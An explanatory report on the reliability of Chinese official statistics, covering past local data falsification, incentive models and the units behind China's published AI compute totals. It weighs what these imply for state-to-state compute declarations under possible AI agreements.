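# Chinese official statistics and the reliability of self-reported AI compute data

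## What a compute declaration contains and who produces China's official figures

China's government compiles official statistics on the country's economic output (GDP), coal use, pollution and, in recent years, the computing power ("compute") it has available for artificial intelligence (AI). Economists have argued for decades about how far to trust the older series. The compute figures raise a newer problem, because if rival states ever agree to limit advanced AI, each will learn about the other partly from the other's own reports. A declaration is a figure that a state formally reports to other parties under an agreement, unlike a statistic that it publishes for use at home.

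If China declared two million AI chips under such an agreement, the number might be right. It might also be an honest undercount, because nobody counted the chips in some university laboratories. It might be accurate for chips in China but leave out the machines that Chinese firms rent abroad. A provincial official might have inflated it, or a ministry in Beijing might have reduced it. These possibilities call for different responses, and China's record with other statistics gives some guide to how likely each one is.

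### Why computing power, and what a state would declare

Chips are easier to count than most of what goes into an AI system because they are physical objects that have to be made, shipped, housed and powered, while code and data are easy to copy and leave little trace. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of how states such as the United States and China could check on each other, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call chips the "fundamental substrate" of AI development and say their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They would track chips from the factory onwards because they doubt that anyone can reliably find a secret data centre later.

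A second reason is that the amount of computation used in a model's main training phase is a rough guide to how capable, and so how risky, the model will be. The European Union's AI Act, for example, already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes a fixed amount of computation.

The guide is rough, though. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and developers can split one training run across many sites, which makes it harder to dismiss any single site as too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart also expect that limits may one day have to cover computation used after a model's main training, including when it answers users. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, point out that even a perfectly verified cap on training may not reduce the danger.

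Proposals for such agreements usually turn on three declared items.

The first is a *chip inventory*, a count of the AI chips that a country or an operator holds, by type and location. An entry might list 12,000 chips of one model and 8,000 of another at a data centre in Guizhou province. Chips located in one country can be used from another. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even an honest inventory of chips in China would miss all of that rented capacity.

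The same data centre might also declare its energy use, such as 15 gigawatt-hours of electricity in March, an average draw of about 20 megawatts. This figure is useful mainly as a cross-check, because chips that did a lot of work must have drawn a lot of power. Baker and colleagues would use power meters to test whether the computing jobs an operator declares account for all the work its equipment must have done.

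The last item is a list of *training runs*, each of them the computation that produces one AI model. An operator might declare that it trained one large model on 10,000 chips between January and March, and give the total number of operations. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of bookkeeping based on such lists, in which the operator records what its chips did and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

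Baker and colleagues use "declared" to mean self-reported. They distinguish between two jobs for an inspector, checking that the declared uses of computing power are what the operator claims and establishing that there are no undeclared uses. If a country accurately describes three data centres but omits a fourth, its declaration is *correct* but not *complete*, and checking the three more carefully will not reveal the fourth.

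### The units

A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication. Training runs are measured in total FLOP, while the speed of a chip or data centre is measured in operations per second. The usual unit for national capacity is the *EFLOPS*, which is a billion billion (10^18) operations per second. Chinese sources also use the PFLOPS, a thousandth of an EFLOPS.

A machine's speed depends on how precisely it handles each number. *FP16*, a format that stores a number in 16 bits, is precise enough for AI work, and the same chip runs much faster in FP16 than in the 32-bit or 64-bit formats preferred in scientific computing. To compare different chips, analysts often convert their computing power into *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the speed of an Nvidia H100, about 989 trillion FP16 operations per second.

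Take a data centre with 10,000 H100s:

- Capacity: 10,000 × 989 trillion ≈ 9.9 × 10^18 operations per second, or 9.9 EFLOPS in FP16. One EFLOPS is therefore about 1,010 H100-equivalents.
- A 90-day training run: 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so at full speed the chips would perform about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Real runs fall well short of full speed. At an assumed 40%, the total is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act.

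If the operator declares the same building's capacity in 32-bit terms, the figure falls to 0.67 EFLOPS, because Nvidia rates the H100 at about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second. A reader who took 0.67 EFLOPS for an FP16 figure would conclude that the building held about 680 H100s, which is too low by a factor of fifteen, even though the declaration was accurate. A capacity figure is therefore close to useless for checking a limit unless it states the number format.

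### Who produces the Chinese figures

Four bodies matter most. The *National Bureau of Statistics* is the central statistical agency. It answers to the State Council, China's cabinet, and compiles GDP, industrial output and energy data, partly from its own surveys and partly from reports by firms and local governments.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) publishes national totals for computing capacity. It regulates manufacturing and telecommunications, which gives it authority over companies that run data centres. Its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), writes white papers that define and estimate computing capacity. Because CAICT is under the ministry, agreement between the two is weak evidence that a number is right.

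The newest of the four is the National Data Administration, which the government set up in 2023 to coordinate data policy and digital infrastructure. Its annual report on "Digital China" put the country's "intelligent computing power", the official term for AI capacity, at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The article does not give the number format for this figure. It also describes a national platform that monitors 1,129 computing facilities. The central government could in principle use such a platform to see what a facility has without asking the province to report on it.

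All of these are domestic statistics, not declarations, and no foreign government has a right to query them. But a declaration would probably draw on them, because a state that had to report its chips next year would start from the registers and surveys it already runs.

### Two levels of reporting, four kinds of fault

A compute figure would go through two different kinds of reporting before it reached a foreign negotiator. *Local-to-centre reporting* covers the figures that firms and local governments send up to Beijing. For example, the operator in Guizhou tells a city bureau that it has 20,000 chips, the province adds up the figures from its cities, and a ministry adds up the figures from the provinces. *State-to-state reporting* covers the figures that Beijing gives to other governments or to an international body.

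Whether provinces report honestly to Beijing and whether Beijing reports honestly abroad are largely separate questions. If provinces fool the central government, it will pass on false numbers in good faith, and even with excellent information it can still send a different number abroad. Automatic meters or penalties for officials who cheat can improve what Beijing knows, but they don't ensure that Beijing shares it. Evidence about provincial cheating therefore can't establish whether Beijing reports honestly to other countries.

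Four kinds of fault can enter along the way.

A *coverage gap* is real activity missing from a statistic because the survey or register never reached it. The compiler doesn't know about the activity, so the remedy is a wider census. A *changed definition* means the compiler has altered what the figure counts, for instance by lowering the speed at which a processor qualifies as an AI chip. The remedy is to write the definition into the agreement and recalculate the old figures whenever it changes. *Falsification* is knowingly reporting a wrong figure for some gain, and the remedy is evidence that doesn't come through the person reporting. *Withholding* is knowing the true figure and not reporting it, and the remedy is a duty to report, together with a search for whatever the declaration leaves out.

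Withheld data is hard to deal with because an inspector has nothing to test. Baker and colleagues mention one approach from nuclear non-proliferation, which is to presume that a state refusing to cooperate is hiding a violation. An agreement can also make the refusal itself a breach, so that nobody has to prove why the state refused.

An official series can be suspended and then redefined, which can mislead readers without anyone falsifying a figure. In August 2023 the National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing the unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24, which had reached a record 21.3% in June. It resumed in January 2024 with a series that excluded students, and the first figure was 14.9%. The new definition was defensible, since a student looking for part-time work is in a different position from a graduate with no job. But anyone who compared the two figures and concluded that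 youth unemployment had improved would have been misled.

The faults are also hard to tell apart from outside, because a data centre missing from China's declaration looks the same to inspectors whether the ministry had never heard of it (a coverage gap) or knew about it and withheld it. If the ministry didn't know, the sensible response is to help it build a better register, but if it did, a better register would only tell Beijing more precisely what it was hiding. An agreement that treats every error as cheating will soon collapse because of honest mistakes, but excusing every error would let a government pass off deliberate omissions as accidents.

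### The diplomatic setting in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no public understanding on reporting AI chips, energy use or training runs. The two governments now talk about AI, but what they have agreed is more limited than it may appear.

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, China and the US agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, an Associated Press report, Wu (2026) judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Before the leaders met again, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, alongside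 the direct alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither side had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

At the next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Describing the outcome, Bessent said both leaders want a human involved in any major military decision that uses AI, AsiaOne reported.

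An incident channel has the same weakness as all state-to-state reporting, which is that the state with something to report decides whether to report it. But the channel is for reporting events, so China and the United States would not learn from it how many chips the other has.

The most ambitious call for disclosure has come from Britain, where Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI on November 30. Britain will pursue the compact when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Under the plan, set out by the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), developers would disclose the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The announcement includes no duty to declare chips or computing power. It also makes companies responsible for disclosure,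 whereas a compute agreement would make states responsible.

Still, it makes Chinese self-reporting a practical question. China belongs to the G20, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the group's Miami summit in mid-December. If China joined a compact of this sort, Chinese companies would have to make disclosures. If they reported to a Chinese ministry, which then informed other governments, those governments would depend on both the companies' and the ministry's reporting. Until some agreement creates real declarations, foreign analysts have to work from the figures that Chinese agencies publish for their own purposes.

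## Find out who reports the number and which way they gain from an error

Most of those figures begin with a company or a local official filling in a form, and the official often stands to gain or lose from the answer. The party organisation one level up chooses the party secretary of a Chinese city, and for decades it judged candidates partly on GDP growth, industrial output and tax revenue. A secretary who hopes for a provincial post therefore competes with the secretaries of other cities on numbers that their own subordinates compile.

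Before 2012, GDP growth in Weihai, a port city in Shandong, ranked near the bottom of the province. Then Sun Shutao took over as party secretary, and the city rose to 7th in 2013 and 2nd in 2015. Sun left in 2018, and the next year Weihai fell to 13th. According to *一条反常“曲线”牵出一个“大案”*, a Chinese account of the investigation, the National Bureau of Statistics confirmed that Weihai had seriously over-reported the figures of its larger industrial firms from 2013 to 2017. The city's former planning chief recalled that Sun named no figure in meetings and said only that Weihai had to be in the front rank, but the districts understood what he wanted.

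Companies' own returns don't guard against this. In 2018 the bureau named cities in five regions where about 200 firms had filed badly exaggerated figures. Caixin's *Five Regions Caught Telling Companies to Cook Their Books* (2018) reported that local statistics staff had told firms what to fabricate and in some cases had filled in the false data themselves. An analyst who checks a city's total against its firms' returns may therefore be comparing two numbers from the same office.

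### The admissions of 2017 and 2018

Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, was the first to admit sending Beijing false data, when its governor acknowledged in January 2017 that it had done so from 2011 to 2014. Officials had exaggerated fiscal revenue by about 20% overall, and some counties had reported twice the true amount, according to Caixin's *Finance Ministry Calls Liaoning Data Inflation ‘Severe Breach of National Law’* (2017). Fortune (2017) reported that the governor blamed city and county officials who wanted to advance their careers.

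A year later Inner Mongolia cut its reported industrial output for 2016 by 290 billion yuan, or 40%, according to Caixin's *Fudged Numbers Revealed as Officials' Performance Redefined* (2018). It also cut its reported fiscal revenue by 53 billion yuan, about a quarter. Some local governments there had asked companies to overpay their taxes and then refunded the extra, according to a news report carried by the bank ICBC. The government of Baotou, a city in the region, had reported revenue of 27.1 billion yuan for 2016. Caixin's *Officials Come Clean About Cooking the Books* (2018) calculates that the real figure was about 13 billion.

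The Binhai New Area, an economic zone in Tianjin, lowered its 2016 GDP by a third, but much of the cut may have come from a change in definition. Binhai had been counting all the activity of companies registered there, including work they did elsewhere, and it switched to counting only activity inside the zone. The announcement, which was later deleted, also mentioned "wringing out" false data but gave no breakdown of the cut, according to Caixin's *Tianjin Economic Zone Cuts 2016 GDP by $102.3 Billion* (2018). Outsiders still can't separate the effect of the new definition from that of the falsification.

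Inner Mongolia produced only about 3% of China's reported output and Binhai just over 1%, according to BOFIT's *New cases of fudged statistics at provincial and local levels* (2018). The central statisticians also plainly did not take provincial totals at face value. The provincial GDP figures summed to 4.8 trillion yuan more than the national figure in 2014 and 2.8 trillion more in 2016, though some of the excess could come from two provinces counting the same company.

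Officials confessed because party inspectors were pressing them and they expected a coming economic census to expose the false figures anyway. Analysts also suggested a financial motive, since a government that reports weak revenue has a better case for transfers from Beijing. Liaoning's confession came from a new governor, and a new governor gains from a low starting point because later growth looks better. Officials can therefore gain from confessing, so the corrected figure could itself be too low.

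### What Beijing does about it

The main structural reform was to have the National Bureau of Statistics, rather than the provinces, run the calculation of each province's GDP from 2019, so that the provincial figures would roughly add up to the national one. The bureau also sends out inspection teams. In May 2026 its newspaper, 中国信息报 (2026), announced that teams had arrived in Xinjiang and at the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs farms, factories and towns in the region. Each team would spend about 13 days on site, and each published a channel for tip-offs. That is a short time to inspect a region three times the size of France, so the teams depend heavily on people being willing to inform.

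In its five-year plan, released in September 2026, the bureau promises to consolidate the unified GDP calculation and pursue serious cases harder. 王 (2026), in *《统计改革发展“十五五”规划》发布*, a Xinhua report, lists the plan's targets as over-reporting, concealment and refusal to report. Under stricter rules for companies, in force since 1 December 2026, the authorities publish a seriously dishonest firm's name for one to three years instead of one, and the firm must wait a year instead of six months before it can apply to clear its name. The state broadcaster's summary, 央视新闻's *国家统计局公布修订后的《统计严重失信企业信用管理办法》* (2026), presents these changes as maintaining the deterrent.

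Each measure leaves a gap. The GDP reform covers only GDP, so it doesn't improve revenue figures and wouldn't improve a count of computer chips. The rules on firms punish the company that signs the form, even though local statistics staff supplied the falsified figures in the 2018 cases.

In June 2026 the party's discipline commission published three new cases of officials faking results. Nanning, the capital of Guangxi, had inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan (about $417 million). The city had once given 15 plots of land to three state-owned companies for free. Officials altered the documents to show prices of up to 500 million yuan, collected the money from the companies, booked it as revenue and returned it as compensation for land. Wei (2026) reported in *Just how far are China's local officials going* that they repeated this up to 18 times with one plot. The method is similar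 to Inner Mongolia's tax refunds eight years earlier. In Jiuquan, in Gansu province, district officials relabelled a park landscaping scheme as flood and pollution control, which got them 55.95 million yuan from a special treasury bond.

This record may show that Beijing wants true data. It bases spending and policy on these numbers, and in 2017 the finance ministry complained that Liaoning's had misled it. But officials in Nanning were using an old trick seven years after Liaoning's confession, which suggests that the campaigns have not removed the reason to cheat. Both can be true, because Beijing punishes false results while still rewarding good ones. The number of published cases mostly reflects how hard inspectors looked and which cases the party chose to publicise, so it is a poor guide to how common the practice is.

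### Targets and limits

Nearly all the errors so far have been overstatements, because the officials had a target to meet and gained from reporting a high number. The same officials have a reason to underreport when they face a limit instead.

The June notice describes a false report about "hidden" debt, which local governments raise through companies they control and keep off their own books. Beijing bans them from taking on more of it, but Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou, added 738 million yuan after the cut-off date of March 2023. In December 2024, with that debt still unpaid, Xiaoshan told its superiors that the two companies involved had cleared all their hidden debt (新京报's *学习教育工作专班中纪委办公厅通报3起政绩观偏差问题* (2026) reprints the text). Unlike Nanning, which claimed money it did not have, Xiaoshan concealed debts. Officials concealed small coal mines in much the same way, by reporting them as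 closed.

There is also a precedent involving computers. In 2017 Xiao Yi, party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province (a different city from the capital of Fujian), helped arrange a $1.69 billion "supercomputer computing service center" with a German cryptocurrency company (TechNode's *Corrupt Chinese official case offers clues on the country's crypto mining ban*, 2021). The center turned out to be a cryptocurrency mine. By 2020, while Beijing was cracking down on the industry, a local firm was running 160,000 mining machines that used a tenth of the city's electricity. Xiao had departments fabricate statistics and move the firm's power use into other categories (Silicon UK's *China Ex-Official Publicly Shamed Over Crypto Corruption*). He promoted the firm as a model of the digital economy and told it to "put up a performance" when other officials came to inspect (Shen, *Crypto-mining Chinese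 official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes*, 2023). In 2023 a court jailed Xiao for life for bribery and abuse of power.

Visitors could see the building in Fuzhou, but Xiao falsified its purpose and its power use, both of which a compute declaration would include. Mining machines perform a single kind of calculation and can't train AI models, but like a data centre, they need a lot of electricity and a large shed. Mining was also hard to ban. Measured Bitcoin mining in China fell to zero by July 2021, yet the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that the country supplied 20% of the world's mining power between September 2021 and January 2022.

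### A simple model

An official has a reason to misreport when the gain is larger than the expected penalty:

gain > chance of detection × penalty

Take a city with 10,000 AI chips. All the amounts below are invented for illustration.

At first the province pays the city a subsidy of 20,000 yuan per installed chip. The city reports 14,000 chips and collects 80 million yuan for 4,000 that don't exist. If anyone finds out, the repayment, fines and ruined careers cost the equivalent of 500 million yuan, but the chance of that is only 10%. The expected penalty is therefore 50 million yuan, which is 30 million less than the city collects for the false chips.

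Some years later, an international agreement caps the city at 6,000 chips. The city still has 10,000, and each earns 30,000 yuan a year after costs. By reporting 6,000 and running the other 4,000 anyway, the city keeps 120 million yuan a year that it would otherwise lose.

| | Subsidy | Cap of 6,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the city | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chips reported | 14,000 | 6,000 |
| Gain from the false report | 80 million yuan | 120 million yuan |
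| Expected penalty | 10% × 500 million = 50 million | 5% × 500 million = 25 million |
| Chance of detection that would deter | above 16% | above 24% |

An inspector is less likely to catch a false report under the cap. Invented chips can be exposed by a count at the declared address, but hidden chips could be at any address, declared or not.

The penalty could change too. A province that pays a subsidy loses money on every chip a city invents, so it has a reason to check. Under an international cap, Beijing might be content for the city to have 4,000 more chips than it admits. If Beijing then chose not to punish the city, there would be no domestic penalty to outweigh even a small gain from lying. Deterrence would depend entirely on what foreign governments could find and what they would do about it. Beijing's punishment of Nanning and Weihai is therefore weak evidence that it would punish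 a city for hiding chips from Americans.

The model is crude because nobody knows the real probabilities and officials don't value their careers in yuan. It also treats the city as one person, but the secretary who gains from a false figure may have moved on before anyone discovers it. An official who expects to be promoted in three years has little reason to fear a penalty that takes ten. Weihai's false figures began in 2013, and the authorities didn't open their investigation of Sun until March 2023. They were looking into corruption and conduct, and the tip about data came up during the investigation.

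### Computing centres today

*全国500座智算中心* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅), says that Chinese local governments are competing to build computing capacity, and that their superiors assess them on the money invested, the number of racks and the capacity in PFLOPS. It counts more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. Even Dong'e, a single county in Shandong, planned one for 1.5 billion yuan.

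Central policy encouraged part of this. A national programme moves computing work to western provinces with cheap electricity, and local leaders there saw a chance to attract investment and raise their standing. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes the subsidies, tax breaks and cheap rent they offered. Shaanxi, which the programme had not chosen as a hub, built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one. Xi Jinping eventually asked a party meeting whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

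Many of the new centres are partly idle. According to CAICT, whose figure is the most cited, China's AI centres supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025 (a card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour), and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reported that a Chinese trade publication had estimated 32% for the first half of 2024. At one new site in the west, built for 100,000 Chinese-made chips, less than 20% of the racks had equipment installed, a measure called the *rack occupancy rate* (上架率).

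These percentages don't all measure the same thing. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), an analysis from the news site Guancha (观察者网), lists five things that people in the industry call "utilisation", from racks with equipment in them to capacity that earns money. It rejects a widely shared estimate that 80% of Chinese data centres are idle, because that number mixes AI centres with ordinary ones. A Tencent Cloud manager reached a figure of 30% by multiplying 0.6, for how fast the chips run, by 0.5, for how fully they are loaded (虎嗅, *警惕算力泡沫*, 2026). CAICT's ratio instead compares hours supplied with hours used, so its similarity to the manager's figure is partly chance and supports it less than it seems to.

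CAICT's figure also can't cover all of China's AI chips. A chip that is available all year supplies 8,760 hours, so roughly 430,000 chips would supply 3.8 billion card-hours. Yet the Chinese magazine Caijing estimated that China added a million AI chips in 2024 alone, and ChinaTalk calls that estimate cautious. If both figures are even roughly right, the idle rate covers less than half of China's AI chips. The chips left out probably include many of the big technology companies' own, which are busy. Alibaba's chief executive told investors that hardly a card in its cloud was unused.

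Some companies also gain from reports that centres sit idle. Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud have lobbied the government to route more computing through cloud services like theirs, and badly run local centres help their case. CAICT's criticism is more persuasive because CAICT belongs to a ministry that promotes the build-out. Its report, *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (中国信通院, 2025), singles out centres led by local governments and state-owned platforms for uneven use, and warns against everyone rushing in at once. *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026), a commentary for the financial outlet Yicai, also identifies local state platforms and smaller operators as central to the problem.

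An inventory that lists idle chips is still accurate, though. The idle centres are evidence that the rewards are strong enough to make cities buy machines for which they have no customers. They don't prove that any city has reported machines that don't exist, and none of the June 2026 cases involved chips. The closest example is what an Alibaba Cloud research director called the "fake 10,000-GPU cluster". The count is accurate but misleading, because the company's 10,000 AI chips are spread across several data centres and can't work together on one model.

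Beijing has responded with another target of at least 60% utilisation for data centres, and it bars new large ones in cities where existing centres run below 50%. A city that wants permission to build now has a reason to exaggerate how much its chips are used.

### How the sign would reverse

Under an agreement that limited chips or training, the same city would want to report fewer chips and less work. The incentive would be stronger for a company whose machines are fully booked, because it would lose revenue on every chip it switched off. A half-empty centre in Gansu could give up some of its unused chips without losing revenue, though it would face embarrassment and still owe the debt it took on to buy them. In the model, its gain from hiding them is close to zero. The centres most likely to be exaggerating today are therefore not the ones most likely to hide chips later, and inspectors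 who spent their time on notorious idle sites would be checking places with little reason to hide any.

While negotiators were still deciding the cap, which might be a percentage of each country's existing stock, both governments would gain from reporting a high starting figure. Old exaggerations could then allow them to add more chips. If the city in the example had entered the agreement with its 14,000 reported chips, it could quietly buy 4,000 more to make its false declaration true.

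A fall in the reported total would be just as hard to interpret. The city might have removed chips, hidden them, or stopped reporting chips that never existed, and as with Binhai's GDP, the total alone would not show which.

The reversal leaves inspectors one advantage. Subsidy claims, tender documents and applications for cheap electricity date from a time when operators wanted to show that they had chips. Since November 2025, for example, China has offered data centres that use Chinese-made chips up to half off their electricity bills. An operator that claimed this discount has told its own government that the chips exist. If inspectors obtained the city's old subsidy claim for 14,000 chips and compared it with a new declaration of 6,000, they would find 8,000 missing. They could not tell at once that 4,000 of these were hidden and 4,000 had never existed. But the city would have to account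 for all 8,000, and it could explain the fictitious ones only by admitting to fraud.

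## Establish what the figure counts: China's published AI compute totals

Comparing an old subsidy claim with a new declaration works only if both count the same chips in the same unit. China's published totals for AI computing power often differ in which chips they count or which unit they use.

Two agencies publish the totals. In August 2025 Xiong Jijun, a vice-minister at MIIT, told an industry conference that China had 788 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing power" at the end of June, according to 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) also attributes that number to the ministry. The National Data Administration's total for the end of 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS, and a Chinese-language Xinhua dispatch gives the number format, FP16, which the Global Times article omits.

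MIIT's next total was 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026). For the end of June, the ministry announced 2,185 EFLOPS in FP16, up 177% in a year (周 and 唐, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, 2026). The newest total, from the National Data Administration, is 2,450 EFLOPS in FP16 at the end of July (高 and 向, *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*, 2026). MIIT's latest five-year plan for the sector sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, one of its 13 main indicators (崔, *《信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划》印发*, 2026).

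To convert a total into H100-equivalents, divide it by the speed of one H100. For June 2026:

2,185 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 2.21 million

| Date | Agency | EFLOPS | H100-equivalents | EFLOPS added per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | MIIT | 788 | 0.80 million | |
| December 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | 1.61 million | 134 |
| March 2026 | MIIT | 1,882 | 1.90 million | 97 |
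| June 2026 | MIIT | 2,185 | 2.21 million | 101 |
| July 2026 | National Data Administration | 2,450 | 2.48 million | 265 |
| 2030 (target) | MIIT | 9,800 | 9.91 million | 139 needed |

The last column combines figures from two agencies. MIIT's figures for March and June 2026 imply growth of about 100 EFLOPS a month, but the National Data Administration's total for July is 265 EFLOPS higher than MIIT's for June. The jump seems more likely to come from the administration counting some capacity that the ministry leaves out than from exceptional growth in July. The administration did not explain the increase when it announced the total.

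A national total in EFLOPS can't replace a chip inventory, even when converted to H100-equivalents, because chips differ in speed. Nvidia designed a slower model, the H20, for the Chinese market, and it performs about 148 trillion FP16 operations per second. If all of China's AI chips were H20s, it would take nearly 15 million of them to reach 2,185 EFLOPS.

The conversion also assumes that the agencies use the ordinary FP16 rating, which the announcements don't confirm. Nvidia advertises a rating twice as high for the H100, but it applies only when the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation. If operators reported the advertised rating, the true June total would be nearer 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

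### From FP32 to FP16

Older Chinese totals use a different number format. In its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), CAICT, the ministry's think tank, converted everything to FP32, the 32-bit format, and arrived at 56 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power for 2020. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) also used FP32.

MIIT's figure for intelligent computing power then jumped from 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 to 748 EFLOPS in the first quarter of 2025. China can't have installed seven times its existing stock in three months, so the ministry almost certainly switched to FP16 in between. 谷 reported in February 2025 that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had put the 2024 total at 725.3 EFLOPS, which also supports this explanation.

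MIIT did not specify a number format for the 788 EFLOPS it announced that August, but it must regard the figure as FP16, because its 177% growth rate is correct only if 788 is the base (2,185 ÷ 788 = 2.77).

The 2025 figure is about eight times the 2024 one, but multiplying the older series by eight is not a reliable way to convert it. An H100 is about 15 times faster in FP16 than in ordinary FP32, while an H20 is only about three times faster. The right multiplier depends on the country's mix of chips in each year, which the agencies don't publish.

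The format also matters for China's targets. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued with five other bodies, set a target of 300 EFLOPS of total computing power by 2025, of which 35%, or 105 EFLOPS, would be intelligent. It didn't specify a number format. Comparing the 788 EFLOPS of June 2025 with the intelligent computing target would suggest that China had beaten it more than sevenfold six months early, but the two figures may not use the same format.

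The plan almost certainly used FP32. Its explanation of one EFLOPS as roughly five Tianhe-2A supercomputers or two million laptops is the same one CAICT used in 2021. An undated official glossary on the Beijing city government's website repeats the comparison and specifies FP32 for a data centre's computing power. The comparison also makes sense only in FP32, because Tianhe-2A's peak speed is about 0.2 EFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.1 in 64-bit, so five of them would make only half an EFLOPS in FP64. Measured in FP32, China's 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 was about 15% above that year's milestone of 78 EFLOPS (30% of 260).

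Provincial figures have the same problem. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 65.51 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power at the end of 2025 but does not give the number format. If the figure is in FP16, it is 4% of the national total. If it is in FP32, and the national ratio of eight applies, it is about a third. An analyst who added up provincial totals without checking their formats could find a large discrepancy that came entirely from the units.

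News reports of the 9,800 EFLOPS target also omit the number format. Many newer chips run twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in FP16, so officials could reach 9,800 in 2030 with half the hardware by changing the unit again.

### Chips sold and chips in data centres

CAICT estimated its early totals by multiplying the number of AI accelerator chips shipped in China in each of the previous six years by their average speed, then adding up the results. The shipment numbers came from IDC and Gartner, another market research firm. This method assumes that every chip works for exactly six years. It includes chips that are still in warehouses and misses chips that entered the country without appearing in the sales data. CAICT also left out personal computers, phones and small devices at the edge of the network, as well as everything in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

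A year later CAICT published two totals for 2021. Data centres and other computing infrastructure had 140 EFLOPS, while the equipment shipped over six years came to 202 EFLOPS, or 44% more. Both are legitimate measures of how much computing power China had, but the gap between them would matter more to a treaty than most cheating would.

The 2021 paper also put China's share of the world's intelligent computing power in 2020 at 52% and the United States' at 19%, which should have made readers suspicious of the method. The National Data Administration now ranks China second.

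### The "6,000 times" headline

In April 2026, The Star used the 1,882 EFLOPS figure to headline a South China Morning Post article *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. The "current estimates" were China's entries on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Dividing 1,882 by 6,000 gives a combined total of about 0.3 EFLOPS for those entries.

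The Top500 ranks individual machines by their measured speed in solving a standard problem in FP64, while MIIT adds up the rated FP16 speed of AI equipment across the country. The article acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable and puts the Chinese total at 120 to 230 EFLOPS in the Top500's format. This conversion accounts for a factor of 8 to 16, but it is probably still too generous, because many AI chips are very slow at FP64 arithmetic. The H20 performs about 1 trillion FP64 operations per second, less than a hundredth of its FP16 speed.

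The conversion still leaves a gap of several hundredfold, but submission to the Top500 is voluntary and most commercial AI data centres never appear on the list. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded it, says that China stopped submitting its most advanced supercomputers amid rising tensions and US export controls. That withholding involves only a small number of supercomputers. The 1,882 EFLOPS were hardly "dark", since a vice-minister had just announced them at a press conference.

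A similar comparison for the United States would be just as misleading, and nobody can make it with official data. The US government publishes no single national figure for AI computing power, because private companies own most of the equipment and measure it in different ways. If China declared 2.2 million H100-equivalents, the US government would have no official total to offer in return. The Star cites estimates from Stanford University and others that the US has between 50% and 75% of global capacity, a range too wide to help a negotiator much.

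### What 71.4% means

MIIT gave a rate of 71.4% for the country's computing facilities alongside the June 2026 total. Xinhua's English report *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) calls this the "overall utilization rate". A reader would naturally take it to mean that China's AI chips are busy 71.4% of the time.

The Chinese report by 周 and 唐 uses the term 上架率, the rack occupancy rate, so 71.4% is the share of racks with equipment in them, regardless of how much the chips are used. The Beijing glossary defines a data centre's "utilisation rate" (利用率) as racks in use divided by total racks and gives 上架率 as another name for it, so the confusion did not originate with Xinhua's translator. The English translation of the 2023 action plan uses a third term, "availability rate".

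The 71.4% also covers all computing facilities, including ordinary data centres that store files and run websites. CAICT's figure of 36.8% of card-hours better indicates how much customers use AI chips.

The 2,185 EFLOPS total already excludes empty racks, because they contain no chips. Multiplying it by 71.4% to find the capacity "in use" would therefore exclude them a second time.

### How the agencies collect the data

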